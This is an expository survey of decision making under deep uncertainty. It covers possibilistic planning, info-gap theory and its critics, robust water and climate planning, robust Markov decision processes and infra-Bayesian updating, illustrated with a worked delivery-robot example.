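A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of planning, in which an agent's action in each state determines how likely it is to reach each next state. Sabbadin (2013), in *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, a paper from 1999, replaced the probabilities with possibilities. A path is as possible as its least possible step. When only the final state matters, a pessimistic agent values a state *s* at

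*u*(*s*) = the maximum over actions *a* of the minimum over next states *s*′ of max(1 − π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), *u*(*s*′)).

For example, if moving right has possibility 1 of reaching a goal worth 1 and possibility 0.2 of slipping into a square worth 0.5, the action is worth min(1, max(0.8, 0.5)) = 0.8. The agent starts from the grades of the final states and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. In Sabbadin's example, a robot in a room of nine squares tries to reach one corner, and the plan stops changing after four rounds.

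If the agent can't observe its state directly, it keeps a possibility distribution over the states and updates it in three steps:

1. After an action, the possibility of each new state is the maximum, over the old states, of min(possibility of the old state, possibility of the move).
2. After an observation, the agent lowers each state's grade to the possibility of that observation in that state, if this is smaller.
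3. It raises the highest remaining grade to 1 and leaves the others alone.

The robot in the earlier example gives "clear" a possibility of 1 and "blocked" 0.4. Its camera then reports "blocked", and the possibility of a false report is 0.2. Step 2 gives 0.2 for "clear" and 0.4 for "blocked", and step 3 raises "blocked" to 1, so the robot now favors "blocked". If the possibility of a false report were 0.5, step 2 would give 0.5 for "clear" and 0.4 for "blocked", and step 3 would restore the original grades. A report that is weaker than the robot's existing information therefore has no effect. Repeating a report also changes nothing, which prevents double counting when one dispatcher repeats another but wastes evidence when the reports are independent.

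A finite scale allows only a finite number of possible beliefs, whereas a Bayesian agent's beliefs form a continuum. The number can still be enormous. In *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs*, Drougard, Farges and colleagues (2013) count about 3.7 trillion for a robot on a nine-square grid with one hidden fact and a five-grade scale. Treating the robot's position as known reduces this to 81.

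They also corrected a flaw in the earlier planning method, which calculated the right values but could choose the wrong actions. If a robot can certainly reach its goal later, staying put and moving toward the goal have the same value, so the robot may stay put forever. Their algorithm changes the planned action only when the change raises the state's value.

Drougard and colleagues tested their possibilistic planner on a simulated robot in a ten-by-ten grid. The robot had to find out which of two targets was the right one and reach it quickly, using images that became less reliable with distance. In the Bayesian planner's model, an image was always at least as likely to be right as wrong, but in the simulation, images were usually wrong when the robot was more than four squares from both targets. Over 10,000 runs, these errors hurt the Bayesian robot's performance more than the possibilistic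 robot's. The Bayesian robot would set out for the wrong target, correct itself on getting close, and then switch targets again while crossing the middle of the grid, where images were unreliable. The possibilistic robot kept its most reliable observation and ignored the later, weaker ones.

This result concerns how the robots learn from a badly modeled sensor and isn't evidence for caution. The possibilistic robot used the *optimistic* rule, which was safe because the robot would always recognize the wrong target on arrival. Drougard and colleagues expected a proof for the pessimistic version to be hard. They gave the Bayesian robot a single, mistaken model of its camera and didn't compare it with one that was unsure how accurate the camera was.

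### Possibility in deep learning

Current work mostly uses the numerical version. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) apply it to neural networks, which often give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data. A Bayesian would average the predictions of all plausible settings of the network's parameters, which takes far too much computation for a large network. Ni and colleagues instead give each setting a possibility that falls as its error on the training data rises. A prediction is then as possible as the most possible setting that produces it.

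Finding that maximum exactly also takes too much computation, so the method, called DAPPr, trains the network to approximate it. This relies on the assumption that a large network can change its answer on one training example without affecting its answers on the others. For each input, the network outputs one positive number per class, and a small total indicates a lack of knowledge. Replacing the usual training objective with DAPPr's takes about ten lines of code.

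The table compares DAPPr with the best of the rival methods that use a single network. The detection scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well a network distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

| Test | DAPPr | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, photographs in 10 classes | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| Detecting house numbers after that training | 91.7 | 91.2 |
| Accuracy, photographs in 100 classes | 70.9% | 69.9% |
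| Detecting house numbers after that training | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| Accuracy, bird species | 56.0% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy, language model on science questions | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| Detecting commonsense questions after that training | 90.2 | 83.9 |

DAPPr leads on most tests, often narrowly. Groups of ordinary networks were more accurate on both sets of photographs, at 93.8 and 75.5 percent. Much of DAPPr's advantage depends on a penalty for supporting wrong classes. Without it, accuracy on bird species falls to 49.6 percent. Ni and colleagues justify the penalty by the principle that an agent shouldn't commit itself beyond its evidence. They also found that DAPPr's uncertainty fell steadily as they added training data, while that of a rival method based on Dempster–Shafer theory sometimes rose.

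These tests all measure predictions and uncertainty estimates. None of them involved choosing between safe and risky actions, facing consequences for mistakes, or deciding when to ask for help. A designer could make a robot stop whenever DAPPr's estimate of uncertainty from lack of knowledge exceeds a threshold, but the robot's caution would depend on where the designer set that threshold.

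## Info-gap decision theory and its record in planning

A designer who can't grade the outcomes by likelihood may still have a best estimate and a minimum result that the agent must achieve. *Info-gap decision theory* needs these two inputs and a rule for widening the estimate into a range. The agent works out how wrong the estimate could be before each option misses the minimum, and picks the option that tolerates the largest error. *Decision making under uncertainty in energy systems* (Soroudi and Amraee, 2019) traces the method to the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's work in 1980. Planners have since applied it to reservoirs, flood defenses, nature reserves and electricity markets.

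### Robustness and opportuneness

An info-gap analysis has three components, which Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, describe in general terms:

- A *system model*, R(*q*, *u*), gives the result of option *q* when the unknown quantity is *u*.
- An *uncertainty model*, U(α), is a family of ranges around the estimate *ũ*. At α = 0 the range holds only the estimate. As α grows, each range contains all the narrower ones, and in general α has no upper limit.
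- A *requirement*, *r*, is the lowest result the agent can accept. The agent may also have a more ambitious goal, *w*, that it can do without.

Two functions then describe each option:

robustness(*q*, *r*) = the largest α for which the minimum of R(*q*, *u*) over U(α) is at least *r*

opportuneness(*q*, *w*) = the smallest α for which the maximum of R(*q*, *u*) over U(α) is at least *w*

Robustness is the largest error an option can tolerate without failing, so higher values are better. Lower values are better for opportuneness, which is the smallest error that must be possible for the option to reach the ambitious goal. If R is a cost, the minimum and maximum swap, and the result must be at most *r* or *w*.

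*Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of agent. An optimizing agent maximizes R(*q*, *ũ*), the result it expects if the estimate is right. A *robust-satisficing* agent maximizes robustness, where "satisficing" means aiming for a result that is good enough. An *opportune-windfalling* agent picks the option with the lowest opportuneness value.

### The shortcut with a requirement

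The delivery robot's estimate of *p*, the probability that the shortcut is clear, is 0.8. Let U(α) contain every probability within α of that estimate. The shortcut's lowest expected value over the range is

200(0.8 − α) − 100 = 60 − 200α,

so its robustness for a requirement *r* is (60 − *r*)/200.

If the robot needs 50, the shortcut has a robustness of 0.05. The safe route is worth 40 whatever the value of *p*, so it always falls short, and the robot takes the shortcut. If the robot needs only 30, the shortcut's robustness rises to 0.15, but the safe route always meets the requirement, so the robot takes it. The higher requirement therefore favors the riskier route.

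The method can also favor a compromise. Suppose a second shortcut has a place to turn around halfway, so the robot can back out if it finds the way blocked. This route is worth 70 if clear and 10 if blocked. Its expected value is 10 + 60*p*, or 58 at the estimated *p*.

| Requirement | Shortcut | Route with turning place | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.005 | fails | fails |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.13 | fails |
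| 40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | cannot fail |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.47 | cannot fail |

The route with the turning place has an estimated value 2 lower than the shortcut's, but for a requirement of 50 it tolerates more than twice as much error. Their ranking reverses at a requirement of about 57. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2016) calls this a crossing of robustness curves.

As long as at least one option meets the requirement at the estimate, a robust-satisficing agent gives up estimated value only for protection. If it passes over the option with the highest estimated value, its choice still meets the requirement at some level of error where that option fails. An opportune-windfalling agent can give up estimated value without gaining protection. Suppose the estimate is 0.65, so that the shortcut is worth 30, and the agent hopes for 50. The agent takes the shortcut because it could be worth 50 if the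 estimate is 0.1 too low, while the safe route could never be worth that much. Yet the safe route is better both by the estimate and in the worst case.

The results also depend on how the designer measures error. *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems*, a 2019 review by Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi, lists ranges that limit the size of an error, its total over time, its rate of change, or the distance from an estimated probability distribution. Many analysts use relative error. Suppose one route still meets the requirement if a probability of 0.8 falls by up to 0.15, and another still meets it if a 0.1 chance of closure rises by up to 0.1. The first route tolerates the larger absolute error, but only 19 percent of its estimate, while the second tolerates 100 percent, so using relative error reverses their ranking.

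### Is it Wald's rule under another name?

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher in Melbourne, has criticized the method since 2006. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, calls it a "voodoo decision theory". His two main objections are that it is an old rule presented as new and that it tests options only near an estimate that may be badly wrong. Sniedovich (2022) repeats both objections and notes that Ben-Haim attended two of his lectures on them in 2007.

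The old rule is Wald's *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst result is best. An info-gap problem becomes a maximin problem if the robot chooses a route and a value of α together. The pair scores α if the route meets the requirement at every probability in U(α), and zero otherwise. With a requirement of 50, the shortcut scores 0.05 when paired with α = 0.05, but zero when paired with α = 0.06, because *p* could then be 0.74 and the shortcut worth only 48. The pair with the best worst-case score always contains the most robust route, so the two formulations give the same answer.

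Ben-Haim (2015) includes the question of whether robust-satisficing is the same as maximin in a list of frequently asked questions about the theory. His case for distinguishing them is based on what the agent has to know. The robot needs the limits of the range, such as 0.6 to 0.9, to apply maximin directly to the value of each route, whereas it needs a requirement instead to calculate robustness. In a passage that Sniedovich quotes, Davidovitch and Ben-Haim write that an analyst can evaluate robustness "even though there is no known worst case".

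Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and a designer shouldn't expect info-gap to offer a kind of protection that worst-case methods lack. But the two approaches need different inputs, as info-gap's defenders argue. A water company, for example, may know how many shortages its customers will accept without knowing how dry the climate could become.

### How far from the estimate does it look?

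Sniedovich's objection to the estimate is more serious. Ben-Haim recommends the method for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess and there is no reason to think nearby values are more likely than distant ones. Yet the agent widens the range only until an option first fails, and ignores how the option performs beyond that point. Sniedovich sums up the method's advice as "Ignore the severity of the uncertainty." He equates the distance to that first failure with the *radius of stability*, which engineers and economists use to study small disturbances.

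The ferry from the earlier example illustrates the problem. Its expected value is 160(1 − *p*). Suppose the safe route has closed and the robot needs 30.

| | Shortcut | Ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the estimate of 0.8 | 60 | 32 |
| Meets the requirement if *p* is | at least 0.65 | at most 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Lowest value for any *p* from 0 to 1 | −100 | 0 |

The method strongly favors the shortcut, which is sensible if 0.8 is a good estimate. If 0.8 is a wild guess, the ferry meets the requirement over most of the possible range, and the shortcut meets it over about a third.

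One reply is that the ranges have no outer limit. Davidovitch and Ben-Haim stress that the agent maximizes robustness "without specifying a limit on the level of uncertainty". An option with very high robustness has therefore passed a test over a wide region, which need not stay close to the estimate. But this doesn't help with the ferry, because the method rejects it as soon as *p* passes 0.81 and does not count its success at 0.3.

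Another reply is to assume that the estimate carries real information. Sniedovich quotes a 2009 paper by Hall and Harvey, who assumed that values "become increasingly unlikely as they diverge" from the estimate. He objects that this assumption appears nowhere in Ben-Haim's books and contradicts the claim that the method needs no likelihoods. The assumption is still much weaker than a probability distribution, because it only ranks values by their distance from the estimate. Nested ranges ranked this way amount to a qualitative possibility distribution. A designer who accepts the assumption has a good reason to begin the search at the estimate, but also concedes that the uncertainty is less than total.

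*When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2016) presents "proxy theorems" on when the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, even though the agent doesn't know the probabilities. The robot's routes include a simple example. If the robot needs 50, the shortcut succeeds when *p* is at least 0.75, and the route with the turning place succeeds when *p* is at least 0.67. The route with the turning place succeeds whenever the shortcut does, so it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of the different values of *p*.

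The shortcut and the ferry don't satisfy this condition. The ferry succeeds at low values of *p* where the shortcut fails, and the reverse is true at high values, so either could be the better choice. A designer can check whether the options all fail in the same direction before using the method. If they do, Sniedovich's objection has little force, but if they fail in opposite directions, the choice depends heavily on the estimate.

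### Testing herds for disease

In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2011) solved the same problem with Bayesian, info-gap and imprecise-probability methods. A customs officer must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. Testing *m* animals costs 1,000(*m* − 1)². If any animal tests positive, the officer has the whole herd destroyed at a cost of 100,000. If an infected herd gets through, the outbreak costs 10 million. The test detects 99.99 percent of infected animals and clears 99.9 percent of healthy ones.

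The officer knows only that the probability that an animal is infected is very small. Troffaes and Gosling assume that infections are independent, which is the worst case for detection. If one sick animal infected the whole herd, a single test would be enough.

The Bayesian analysis uses four prior distributions for the infection rate, with averages of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 per thousand animals. The officer minimizes the expected loss by testing 2, 3, 6 and 10 animals, respectively.

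The info-gap analysis starts from an infection rate of zero and widens the range upward. The officer sets the largest acceptable expected loss and finds the number of tests that keeps the loss below this limit over the widest range of infection rates. The third method takes the range from the info-gap analysis, admits every probability distribution over it, and applies maximality, which excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under all of these distributions.

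| Largest acceptable expected loss | Info-gap choice | Highest infection rate tolerated (per thousand) | Choices permitted by maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 tests | 0.21 | 1 to 2 tests |
| 1 million | 4 tests | 0.43 | 1 to 4 tests |
| 2 million | 6 tests | 0.91 | 1 to 6 tests |
| 3 million | 10 tests | 1.48 | 1 to 10 tests |
| 4 million | 13 tests | 2.16 | 1 to 13 tests |

As in the shortcut example, a stricter requirement leads to less protection. An officer who insists on an expected loss of at most 0.5 million tests two animals, while one who accepts 4 million tests thirteen. The strict officer can meet the limit only if infection is very rare, in which case more tests would waste money.

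The Bayesian and info-gap officers both test 10 animals when the expected loss is about 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling don't find this surprising, because the two analyses assume similar levels of infection. In this problem, the assumed infection rate affects the number of tests more than the choice between those two methods does.

### When info-gap and Γ-minimax agree

Troffaes and Gosling then prove that the match between info-gap and the imprecise-probability methods is not a coincidence. They compare info-gap with *Γ-minimax*, which is Γ-maximin stated for losses instead of gains. Their result leaves the options and losses unchanged, unlike the translation into Wald's maximin.

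Let *L*\*(*h*) be the smallest worst-case expected loss that any option achieves when the range has size *h*. This can only stay level or rise as the range widens. The info-gap choice for a loss limit *c* is the same as the Γ-minimax choice for a range of size *h* if

- *L*\*(*h*) = *c*, so that the best option just meets the limit at *h*, and
- *L*\* has a positive slope just beyond *h*, so that no option meets the limit over a wider range.

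Under these conditions, the greatest achievable robustness is *h*. An option reaches it only if its worst-case loss at *h* is no more than *c*, and *c* is the smallest worst-case loss of any option at *h*. The most robust options are therefore the ones that Γ-minimax picks.

In the shortcut example, a requirement of 50 corresponds to a range of 0.05 on either side of the estimate. At that range the shortcut's worst case is 50 and the safe route's is 40, so a Γ-maximin robot also takes the shortcut. Both robots also take it at a requirement of 44, which corresponds to a range of 0.08. A demanding requirement makes the robot bolder because it has the same effect as a narrow range, so a designer who wants a cautious robot must set the requirement low enough.

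For a requirement of 40 or less, the conditions fail. Once the range exceeds 0.1, the best worst case stays at 40, because the robot can always take the safe route. At a range of exactly 0.1, both routes have a worst case of 40, so Γ-maximin ranks them equally. The info-gap robot prefers the safe route, which meets the requirement at every larger error too. Troffaes and Gosling give a similar example and think any reasonable person would agree with info-gap's choice.

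They also give an example that goes the other way. One option's worst-case loss is always 1 lower than another's, but both losses jump by 3 when the range passes a certain size. If the loss limit falls inside both jumps, both options fail at the same point and so have equal robustness. Info-gap therefore ranks them equally, while Γ-minimax correctly picks the option with the lower worst-case loss.

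A second theorem is that if *L*\* keeps rising as the range widens from zero to *h*, every info-gap choice for the corresponding loss limits is also maximal for the range *h*. In the herd problem these choices make up the whole maximal set, but in general they may leave out some maximal options. Info-gap analysis can therefore help an agent that uses maximality by showing which permitted option suits which requirement.

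### Groundwater and electricity

Harp and Vesselinov applied info-gap theory to a spill modeled on a real site at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Contaminated soil lies above an aquifer that supplies a town with water, and managers must decide what fraction of the contaminant to dig out. They don't know how quickly the rest will reach the aquifer, because a single heavy storm could wash down a large amount. If no soil is removed, the estimated rate at which the contaminant enters the aquifer starts at 1,000 kilograms a year per meter of aquifer depth and falls by about 5 percent a year.

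The uncertainty model measures the total squared difference between the true inflow and the estimate over time, as a share of the total squared estimate. This allows for either one huge surge or many small ones. At each moment after the cleanup, robustness is

(legal limit − predicted concentration) / (effect of one unit of error on the concentration),

and the managers use the lowest value over all times. The legal limit is 25 kilograms per cubic meter, and they hope to stay below 5.

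| Fraction removed | Error tolerated before breaking the legal limit | Error needed for the hoped-for level to be possible |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 57% |
| 6% | 1% | 56% |
| 50% | 39% | 39% |
| 76% | more than 39% | none |

These figures are useful to a manager who might otherwise remove 6 percent because the model predicts that this is enough, but they don't determine how much to remove. Digging out everything gives unlimited robustness, though Harp and Vesselinov admit that the cost may be unjustifiable, and their analysis doesn't include it. A manager who chooses 50 percent has to judge that an error above 39 percent is unlikely enough to risk, which is the kind of judgment the method was meant to avoid.

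In *Robust decision analysis for environmental management of groundwater contamination sites*, Vesselinov, O'Malley and Katzman (2013) chose one of four places for a new monitoring well at another simulated site. Ten existing wells gave too little information to determine the shape of the contaminated area. In the worst case, each new well would find only the background level of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, so robustness could not separate the options. They chose by opportuneness instead. One well could detect contamination above the limit of 5 if the existing readings were wrong by 0.5, another needed errors of 2, and the other two never reached the limit within the errors they tested. Choosing the first well makes sense for a search, but it isn't cautious because it relies on the best case.

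Electricity buyers use info-gap mainly to handle uncertain prices. Majidi and colleagues describe large consumers that can sign fixed contracts or buy on a market where the price changes by the hour. Suppose a factory expects to pay $5,000 on the market and could sign a contract for $5,400. If its budget is $5,200, the contract is too expensive, but the market option stays within budget as long as the price rises by no more than 4 percent. If its budget is $5,500, the market option allows for a 10 percent rise, while the contract is certain to stay within budget. The factory therefore chooses the riskier market option when its budget is tighter, as the robot does when it needs 50.

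Soroudi and Amraee contrast info-gap with *robust optimization*, in which the designer fixes the range of possible prices in advance and finds the plan with the lowest worst-case cost in that range. Info-gap instead fixes the acceptable cost and finds the widest range of prices that a plan can withstand without exceeding it. As in Troffaes and Gosling's theorem, the two approaches often lead to the same plan if the range and the acceptable cost correspond.

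### Climate policy

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed *robust decision making*, which begins with a large set of possible futures instead of one estimate. Analysts test each plan in all the futures, look for the conditions in which it performs badly, and use the results to compare or improve the plans.

In a 2012 study, Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues compared this method with info-gap. They tested four strategies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions against 2,662 possible futures, using an economic model in which high carbon dioxide levels could collapse the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. According to the abstract, which Sniedovich reproduces in his review of an earlier draft, the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". The abstract attributes the differences to the order of the analysis, the treatment of gains and losses, and the use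 of incomplete information about probabilities. An info-gap analyst works outward from an estimate and counts possible gains separately, through opportuneness.

Sniedovich questions the need to search outward from an estimate when there are only four strategies and 2,662 futures. A computer could check all 10,648 combinations, and then the choice of estimate wouldn't matter. He also objects that he couldn't check the results because the draft didn't specify the function that scores each strategy. The first objection applies to any problem with a short list of futures. Info-gap has a clearer advantage when the possible errors have no known limit, because no one can list every case.

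Hall and colleagues also wrote that neither method strictly ranks the options and that both inform decision makers' judgment. Sniedovich replied that Ben-Haim presents his theory differently, and quoted the instruction "Choose the most robust from among these alternatives." The difference matters because a committee can discuss a set of robustness curves, but a software agent needs a fixed requirement and a rule for acting on it.

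McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, used the economic model on which Hall and colleagues based theirs. They found that more robust strategies invest more in cutting emissions in the near term, so caution in this case means acting sooner and spending more.

### Water supply in Sussex

Roach, Kapelan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*. They planned 50 years of new reservoirs, pipelines and treatment works for a part of southeast England that is short of water. They tested plans against 288 futures, each combining one of 72 river flow scenarios with one of four demand scenarios. A plan passed in a given future if its risk of shortage was no higher than in the previous 50 years, when the existing system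 would have run short on 20 days.

They use the term "robust optimization" differently from Soroudi and Amraee. A search program generates plans, tests each in all 288 futures, and keeps those that offer the most robustness for their cost. Robustness here is the share of futures in which the plan passes, wherever those futures lie.

To apply info-gap, Roach and colleagues ranked the flow and demand scenarios by severity and started from the middle of both rankings. They then tested neighboring scenarios and continued outward from each one that the plan passed. A plan's robustness was the number of scenarios it passed before failures blocked every path outward. They tested 28,000 randomly generated plans this way.

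The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. A plan had to cost more than £60 million to score even 2 percent, and no plan on the list of best trade-offs scored between 20 and 60 percent. The main reason was blocking. A plan might fail in an early drought, before a new reservoir is ready, but pass in a later drought that does more damage overall. Because the later drought ranks as more severe, the info-gap search stops before reaching it, and the plan gets no credit for passing.

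Some of the cost difference comes from how the plans are scored. Info-gap counts only the futures that the search reaches, so a plan can never score higher under info-gap than under a count of all 288 futures. A plan that costs more to reach 80 percent by the info-gap count may pass in well over 80 percent of all the futures. The comparison therefore doesn't show that info-gap provides less protection for the same money.

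The methods did produce different construction plans. Among plans scoring above 60 percent, those from info-gap regularly started with a large reservoir, which would supply 26 million liters a day for £47.8 million. Those from robust optimization usually started with a plant to reuse treated wastewater, which would supply 19 million liters a day for £36.7 million, and later added underground storage or another river intake. To score well under info-gap, a plan had to pass in a connected block of futures around the middle, including those with early droughts, so it needed more water sooner.

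Roach and colleagues also tested Sniedovich's concern about the estimate by starting the search from milder and more severe scenarios. This barely changed the highly robust plans, because the block of futures they passed in was large enough to include all three starting points. Below 50 percent robustness, starting from a mild scenario produced cheaper plans. In this case, stopping at the first failures affected the plans more than the choice of starting point. A designer with a finite list of futures can avoid the problem by testing every plan in all of them.

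Roach and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Matrosov, Woods and Harou in which info-gap and robust decision making also ranked different water plans as best. In Sussex, however, all the best plans under both methods included a new intake on the River Arun and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir in winter. Both methods also called for more water earlier than the local company had planned. Roach and colleagues link this partly to the company's reliance on a single projection of supply and demand, which leaves out the variation caused by droughts.

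## Learning agents that plan for the worst case

The Sussex planners compared complete 50-year plans before construction began. A software agent usually makes many small decisions and sees the result of each before making the next. *Reinforcement learning* is the study of agents that learn by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Most of its theory assumes that a fixed probability distribution governs the results of each action. Some researchers replace that distribution with a set of possibilities, either in the agent's model of a single step or in its hypotheses about the whole environment.

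### Robust Markov decision processes

In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent doesn't know the exact probability of reaching each next state. It has only a credal set K(*s*, *a*) of distributions over next states for each state *s* and action *a*. Garud Iyengar published much of the theory in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui in separate work. The agent values a state by the *worst-case Bellman equation*,

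V(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* in K(*s*, *a*) of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′)V(*s*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A precise Bayesian with a known model uses the same equation without the minimum. To solve it, the agent starts from any guess at the values and applies the right-hand side over and over. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the values converge.

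The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the set of models is *rectangular*, meaning that nature, the imaginary opponent who picks the worst model, can choose at each state independently of its choices elsewhere.

Suppose the shortcut crosses a bridge and then a tunnel. A road crew is working all week at one of them, but the robot doesn't know which. The one with the crew is open 80 percent of the time and the other is open 95 percent of the time, independently. Wherever the crew is, the shortcut is clear with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so it is worth 52 and beats the safe route's 40. A rectangular model takes the worst case at each step separately, so it allows the crew to be at the bridge when the robot crosses it and at the tunnel when the robot gets there. The probability that the shortcut is clear then falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the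 shortcut is worth 28, and the robot takes the safe route. It gives up 12 points to guard against a case that can't happen, because the crew stays in one place all week.

Designers accept this excess pessimism because the alternative is hard to compute. Without rectangularity, the worst model at the bridge depends on what the same model implies at the tunnel, so the agent can't work backward one state at a time. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They also studied a milder form of rectangularity, in which the model for each state is fixed before the agent acts. The agent can then gain by randomizing, as the robot did when it tossed a coin between the shortcut and the ferry.

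An agent can also use a set of transitions to make its model smaller. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction to a theory that builds on these models, describes how an agent can merge many detailed states into one coarse state. For example, the robot might stop tracking the weather and let the probability of "clear" be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. The smaller model has less detail, but its worst-case guarantees still hold in the full model.

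Planning with a given set of models is different from learning which set is right. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, observe that most learning research on robust Markov decision processes assumes that the agent trains on the model at the center of its set, such as a simulator, and then works in a real environment close to that model, which requires the simulator to be accurate enough. They want an agent that can learn directly from the world, and give a household robot as one example. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles, but only a set can describe the people around it, who may also react to what it did earlier.

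### When the truth is outside the models

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning with sets of distributions that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. It addresses the problem the delivery robot had when its hypotheses did not include the true clear rate. A wider prior would have fixed that case, but Kosoy argues in an interview on the podcast AXRP that no prior is wide enough in general. An agent can work only with hypotheses that are simpler to compute than the agent itself, while the world contains the agent and perhaps other agents that are just as complex. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all simple therefore gives probability 1 to the false claim that the world is simple.

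Kosoy's solution is to let a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose the agent watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and one hypothesis is that every second digit is zero. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions that make those digits zero, with no restriction on the others. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over the set. Kosoy answered that the average would be a single distribution, which would make definite predictions about the other digits, even though they may follow a pattern too complex for any computer to predict.

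The agent still has a prior, but the prior assigns weights to sets. If hypothesis *i* has weight *wᵢ* and credal set Kᵢ, the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σ *wᵢ* × (lowest expected value of the plan over Kᵢ).

The agent averages across hypotheses like a Bayesian and applies Γ-maximin within each hypothesis, which is a set of probability distributions. It is an ordinary Bayesian agent if every set contains only one distribution, and an ordinary Γ-maximin agent if there is only one hypothesis.

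In return, the agent can get a guarantee that doesn't require an exact model of the world. Suppose two of the robot's hypotheses are true, that the shortcut's chance of being clear is at least 60 percent every day and that it is at least 75 percent. If the robot knew only the first, it could guarantee 40 by taking the safe route. Knowing the second would let it guarantee 50 by taking the shortcut. As Appel and Kosoy point out, a learner that does well under every hypothesis on its list will in the long run average at least about as much as the best guarantee based on a true hypothesis. Here that is 50, even if the actual chance changes daily in a way no hypothesis describes. An agent that planned for the best case in each set would have no such guarantee.

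### An update that remembers the other branch

A learning agent must revise its sets of distributions as evidence arrives. Kosoy and Appel found that the obvious method, updating every distribution in a set by Bayes' rule, could make an agent abandon a good plan.

Suppose a lamp at the depot is green on half of mornings and amber on the other half. One color means the shortcut is clear with probability 0.9, and the other means it is clear with probability 0.6, but the robot doesn't know which is which. In model 1, green indicates the 0.9 probability, and in model 2, amber does. Before it looks at the lamp, the robot can compare four plans.

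| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shortcut on green, safe route on amber | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Safe route on green, shortcut on amber | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Always take the safe route | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The best plan is always to take the shortcut. Now the lamp shows green. If the robot updates each model separately, the probability of "clear" is anything from 0.6 to 0.9, and the shortcut's lower expectation is 20. The robot switches to the safe route. It would do the same on amber, so it always ends up with 40, although its own plan guaranteed an average of 50. (The widening of the range, whichever color appears, is called dilation.)

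Infra-Bayesianism prevents the switch by storing more than a probability distribution. Its basic object is an *affine measure*, which consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. The scale records how strongly the model predicted what the agent has seen. The offset records how much value the model assigned to branches that the agent now knows did not happen. An option *f* is worth

λ × E(*f*) + *b*,

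where E is the expected value under μ, and the agent judges the option by the lowest such value in its set. At the start, every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

When the agent observes an event, it updates each affine measure in three steps:

1. It multiplies the scale by the probability that μ gave to the event.
2. It adds to the offset the old scale, times the probability that the event would not happen, times the expected value of the agent's plan in that case.
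3. It updates μ by Bayes' rule.

A final adjustment returns the whole set to a standard scale, but it doesn't change the ranking of options. In the lamp example, the robot's plan for amber was to take the shortcut, which is worth 20 on amber in model 1 and 80 in model 2. After green, the two affine measures are:

| | Scale | Probability of clear | Offset | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
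| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Worst case | | | | 50 | 30 |

The robot takes the shortcut, as planned. These values equal those of the matching plans in the first table, and this equality holds in general. The scaled term is the part of a plan's value that comes from the branch the agent is in, and the offset is the part that comes from the other branch. Together they give the value the agent gave the whole plan at the start, so an option that was best then is still best after the update.

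The agent needs both the scale and the offset. Suppose that under model 2 green appeared on only 1 percent of mornings. A green lamp would then be strong evidence for model 1, but an agent that updates the models separately ignores this and guards against both equally. An agent that kept the scales and dropped the offsets would do no better. Its values for the shortcut would be 40 under model 1 and 0.2 under model 2, and its values for the safe route would be 20 and 0.4, so it would choose the safe route because of model 2, which had just predicted badly. With the offsets included, both routes have values above 79 under model 2, so model 1 sets the worst case and the robot takes the shortcut.

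The rule is older than infra-Bayesianism. Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose axioms support Γ-maximin, described an equivalent rule in terms of preferences between acts in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). Their rule requires the agent to specify what it would have received if the observed event had not happened. If the agent specifies the best possible result and the credal set comes from a belief function, the update matches Dempster's rule. Kosoy told AXRP that the main new step in infra-Bayesianism was to connect imprecise probability with reinforcement learning.

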